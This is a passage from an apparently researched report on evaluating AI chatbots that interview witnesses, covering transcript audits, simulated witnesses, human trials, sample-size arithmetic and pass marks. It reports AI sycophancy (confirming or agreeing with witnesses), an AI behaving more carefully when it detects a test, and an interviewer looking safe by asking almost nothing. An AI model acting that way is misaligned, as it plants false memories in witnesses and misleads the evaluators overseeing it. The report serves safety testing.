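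Labelling whole messages also hides problems. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o classified a survey chatbot's questions by purpose, and about 65% had more than one, such as thanking people for an answer while asking for an example. In an interview, a confirmation could go unnoticed if it were attached to a good open question. The phrase-by-phrase method in *Pushback in a Haystack* suits interviews better, because it marks praise and confirmation separately wherever they occur in a reply.

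No published study appears to have combined these methods to measure how often a current chatbot adds details when it interviews adult witnesses. In such a study, overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of the software that flags suggestive questions. If 100 of 10,000 questions are suggestive, a program that never flags anything is useless but still right 99% of the time. One that catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the others is right about 98% of the time, yet it leaves a person only 288 questions to read instead of 10,000. Developers should report what share of the suggestive questions the software finds. They can check this by hiding known examples in the transcripts and having people read a sample of the questions it didn't flag.

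### Stage one: an audit of transcripts

The cheapest test is to read what the AI has written. An audit doesn't require anyone to know what really happened, because the auditor only has to check whether each detail came from the witness. These are the main things to count, using an invented theft as the example:

| Problem | The witness has written | The AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| New detail | "A man ran past me." | "What colour was his hood?" |
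| Stronger wording | "He took my bag." | "What happened after he snatched it?" |
| Confirmation | "I think it was about six." | "Yes, that fits." |
| Pressing | "I don't know." | "What's your best guess?" |
| Lost uncertainty | "He might have had a beard." | "You said he had a beard. Tell me more." |

Auditors should count every new detail the AI introduces, even if it later turns out to be true. A witness who first hears a detail from the AI can no longer provide independent evidence of it. Auditors should count true and false details separately, however, because only the false ones can create a false memory.

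Each count also needs a sensible denominator. If witnesses say "I don't know" in ten of 400 answers and the AI presses them after five of those answers, it has pressed in about 1% of its replies but after half of the "I don't know" answers. The second figure describes its behaviour far better.

Two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which system produced it. A language model can do a first pass, preferably in a new conversation. In the repetition experiment, most models corrected their own false statements when shown them again in a new conversation. Hedrih reports that the exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the fewest errors but corrected none of its four. Any audit that relies on the same model will therefore miss some errors.

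### Stage two: simulated witnesses

Developers can test the AI on a simulated witness played by another language model. This lets them create difficult situations that real transcripts may not contain, and repeat them thousands of times without risk to anyone's memory. They start with a written account of an event and decide what the witness noticed, missed and got wrong. The simulated witness can then say "I don't know", change the subject, ask "Is that right?" or beg the AI to fill in a gap.

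Because developers know what happened in the event, they can tell which of the AI's additions are false. They should give some versions of the AI a case file and others nothing, to see whether details leak from the file into its questions. They should also test each situation many times, because the AI's responses can vary. When Järvilehto and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same interview extract 30 times with their better prompt, its most common type of question accounted for only about 72% of its answers.

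A test interview without false details doesn't show that an AI never introduces them. If an AI introduces a false detail in 1% of its questions, and each question is independent, it has a 67% chance (0.99^40) of asking 40 questions without introducing one. The other 33% of such interviews would contain at least one false detail.

Showing that the error rate is low takes many trials. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without an error, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of error-free trials.

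The interview is a safer unit to count than the question. If an AI asks 300 questions without an error, at 40 questions per interview, it has completed fewer than eight interviews, and a third of all its interviews could still plausibly contain an error. Completing 300 interviews without an error would lower the plausible limit to about 1% of interviews, but that takes 12,000 questions, which is feasible only with simulated witnesses. Questions in the same interview also aren't fully independent, since an AI that has invented a car may keep asking about it.

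Testing the AI on simulated people can show what the AI writes, but not what a person would remember. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children’s Advocacy Centers* found that a model trained to play a child mirrored key aspects of how children respond in real interviews. Such a model is a plausible conversation partner, but it has no memory to distort when it answers "yes" to a leading question. For the simulated children tested by Haginoya and colleagues, the developers set the chance of a false "yes" based on earlier research.

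The choice of model can also affect the result. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had models act as social media users and rate statements for truth, and found that the effects of repetition depended on the model. Developers should therefore simulate witnesses with several models and never count a simulated witness's "false memories" as evidence about people. Simulated witnesses may also write more clearly than someone typing on a phone after a robbery, and the AI being tested may behave more carefully if it detects that the conversation is artificial.

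### From an error to a false memory

The risk that a detail becomes a false memory is the chance that the AI introduces it multiplied by the chance that the person then adopts it. The first two stages estimate only the chance that the AI introduces it.

The robbery-video experiment gives a rough figure for how often people accept false details. Right after the interview, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted planted details about 25 percentage points more often than people who had not been misled. If an AI introduces a false detail in 1% of its questions and witnesses accept a quarter of those details, the risk is 0.25% per question. Over 40 questions, about 9.5% of witnesses would accept at least one false detail.

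The 25% could easily be too high or too low for another system. The chatbot in that experiment repeated and defended each planted detail, as instructed, whereas an ordinary AI might mention a false detail once and drop it. The multiplication works only if both numbers refer to the same kind of error, so researchers need to measure how often people adopt errors that the AI really makes.

### Stage three: people who watched an event

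In the last stage, volunteers watch a recorded event and the AI interviews them. Because the interviews in the robbery-video experiment differed in several ways at once, a new trial needs comparison groups that separate those differences:

| Group | What a comparison with the AI group shows |
|---|---|
| No interview | Whether the AI adds errors beyond ordinary forgetting, and whether it helps recall |
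| Written form with neutral questions | Whether a conversation is any better or worse than a form |
| Scripted chatbot with the same questions | Whether letting the AI compose its own replies adds risk |
| Trained human interviewer | Whether replacing a person with the AI makes things better or worse |

The human group needs many interviewers. If only four people conduct 200 interviews, one who often asks leading questions could make the AI look safe by comparison.

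An AI that behaves normally makes too few errors to study in a trial. If 1% of its questions contained a false detail, 200 interviews of 40 questions each would contain about 80 false details, and people would later remember perhaps 20 of them as real. A memory test written before the interviews would miss nearly all of these, because nobody can predict which details the AI will invent, such as a hood or a lookout.

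Researchers can deal with this by running two trials. The first measures how much harm the AI does in ordinary use. The AI behaves normally, and before the delayed test, researchers read each transcript and add questions about whatever the AI introduced. A participant from the no-interview group answers the same added questions, to show how often people get them wrong without an interview. The second trial estimates the chance that people adopt an error. Researchers take typical errors from the first two stages and plant five of them in every interview, in the AI's own wording.

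People should take a memory test soon after the interview and another at least a week later. Some should take only the later test, since an early test can introduce details, as it may have done in the robbery-video experiment.

Each test should begin with free recall, followed by specific questions. "Yes" should be the right answer to about half of these questions, and some should be about false details that nobody has mentioned, to catch people who say yes to everything. The source test should come last, because taking it makes people more careful, and it should include a "not sure" option.

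After the trial, researchers have to undo any false beliefs and memories the AI caused. The evidence that corrections work on beliefs is encouraging. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and later corrections reversed the effect. But people can stop believing a false detail and still picture it, so researchers can't assume that corrections will work as well in a memory trial. They should name every false detail plainly, replay the relevant part of the video and then ask about the memories again. A general remark that the AI may have made mistakes would have the same weakness as the indirect corrections in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

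People who take the delayed test can't receive this debriefing until afterward, so they may live with a false memory for a week. That is a small burden if the memory is of a robber's hood in a video, but it would be unacceptable for a memory of their own childhood.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding and on how much people vary. Suppose that each person can have up to five false memories and researchers want to detect an average increase of 0.25, equal to five extra false answers in every 100. They assume a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.9. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the increase is real. The standard formula for each group is:

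2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 200 people

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 50 people per group, the same formula gives a smallest detectable increase of about 0.5, which is twice as large.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. In the robbery-video experiment by Chan and colleagues, the standard deviation in the first test was 0.82 for the survey group, 1.28 for the scripted chatbot group and 1.24 for the generative chatbot group. With standard deviations as large as those in the chatbot groups, detecting an increase of 0.25 would take about 400 people per group. A study with 50 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 or more. The two chatbot groups differed by 0.48 in the first test, which was only just significant.

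If researchers compare the AI with all four other groups and apply the strict Bonferroni adjustment, they need about 290 people per group instead of 200, even with a standard deviation of 0.9. That makes about 1,450 people in total, before allowing for those who don't return for the delayed test or who take only that test.

A small trial will often find no significant difference between an AI and a human interviewer even when there is one, so such a result doesn't show that the AI is safe. It is better to set the largest acceptable increase in false memories beforehand and check whether the results rule out a larger one. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the AI group averages 0.05 more false memories than the human-interview group. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.9, the true difference plausibly lies between −0.13 and 0.23, so the AI passes because the whole range is below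 the limit. With 50 per group, the range is −0.30 to 0.40, which extends above the limit, so the trial has not shown that the AI is safe enough.

### Where to set the pass mark

No published standard appears to limit how many errors an AI interviewer may make. It would be strange to require perfection, since human interviewers don't achieve it. Even after feedback training, the specialist police officers in Estonia asked about two suggestive questions per interview. An AI that introduced a detail in 1% of its questions would do so an average of 0.4 times in a 40-question interview. The two counts are defined differently, but an AI could easily make some errors and still lead witnesses less than trained people do.

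One good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than human interviewers is that it may repeat the same mistake with several witnesses. Ten officers who each question one witness to a robbery will probably make different mistakes, but one AI that questions all ten may suggest the same wrong getaway car to several of them. Their matching accounts will then look like strong evidence. An audit should therefore count the AI's errors and check whether they repeat across witnesses to the same event.

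For police interviews, a reasonable starting point would be 300 simulated interviews in a row with no false detail and no confirmation, followed by a trial that rules out an increase of more than 0.25 over trained interviewers. An insurer handling a scratched bumper could accept a looser limit, because the consequences are smaller and photographs often exist. A school chatbot needs a different test, in which a simulated child reports an incident and the chatbot should ask for an account once, add nothing and involve the right adult. For therapy and companion chatbots, researchers can't ethically plant memories of abuse to measure the harm, so the pass mark has to rest on transcripts, and a chatbot should fail if it suggests even once that a user has forgotten a trauma.

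Some systems only advise the interviewer. The University of Portsmouth's *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* (2026) describes a possible police use in which software prompts officers with open, non-leading questions during witness interviews. An officer can reject a bad prompt, but may also trust it and read it out. The test should therefore compare the questions officers ask with and without the software.

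### Testing again after every change

A pass applies only to the version tested, and a newer version can perform worse. In the film experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o confirmed the Hitler scene for 34% of films, its successor GPT-4.1 for 55% and GPT-5 for 46%.

Changing the prompt can matter more than changing the model. When Järvilehto and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's prompt for the interview extracts, the share of yes/no questions fell from 33.4% to 3.7%. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models complied with up to 100% of illogical requests about equivalent drugs, but that better prompts and further training led them to reject nearly all such requests. Such gains could disappear just as quickly if someone edits the prompt for another reason.

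A company that makes its AI interviewer warmer to put witnesses at ease should repeat the tests, even if the questions are supposed to stay the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, so the warmer interviewer may agree with witnesses more.

The first two stages are easy enough to repeat after every update. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 questions from each version, or roughly 58 interviews of 40 questions, and more if errors cluster. Developers should mix old scenarios, which allow a direct comparison, with new ones that nobody has tuned the system to pass. Trials with people are slower, but developers need to run a new one if the AI starts making a different kind of error, because the old figure for how often people adopt its errors may no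 longer apply.

### Counting what people lose

An AI could pass every test so far by asking almost nothing. With simulated children, GPT-4's interviews produced fewer than half as many wrong details as trained professionals' interviews did, but also fewer than a third as many relevant ones. A test that counted only errors would rank GPT-4 above the professionals, even though it was the less useful interviewer.

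A trial should count the true details that people report as well as the false ones. The scoring list of 111 details used by Dando and Adam would work well, because it shows which true details each person leaves out. It can also reveal damage that a test of only planted details would miss. For example, a witness who loses trust in the AI interviewer may doubt true details that it repeated, and a summary that omits a shopkeeper may lead the witness to omit him too.

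People differ more in how many correct details they report than in how many false memories they form, so this part of the trial needs its own sample size calculation. In Dando and Adam's experiment, the standard deviation was about 15 details in the two groups that gave an initial account. Detecting a loss of five details would take about 140 people per group. Groups of 30, the size they used, could reliably detect only a loss of about 11.

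Researchers should report the true details an AI interview adds separately from the false ones. If an interview adds ten true details and one false one, a single accuracy score may improve, but whether the interview did more good than harm depends on what the false detail is. Wrongly remembering an extra parked car may not matter, but wrongly remembering that someone carried a gun could send that person to prison.
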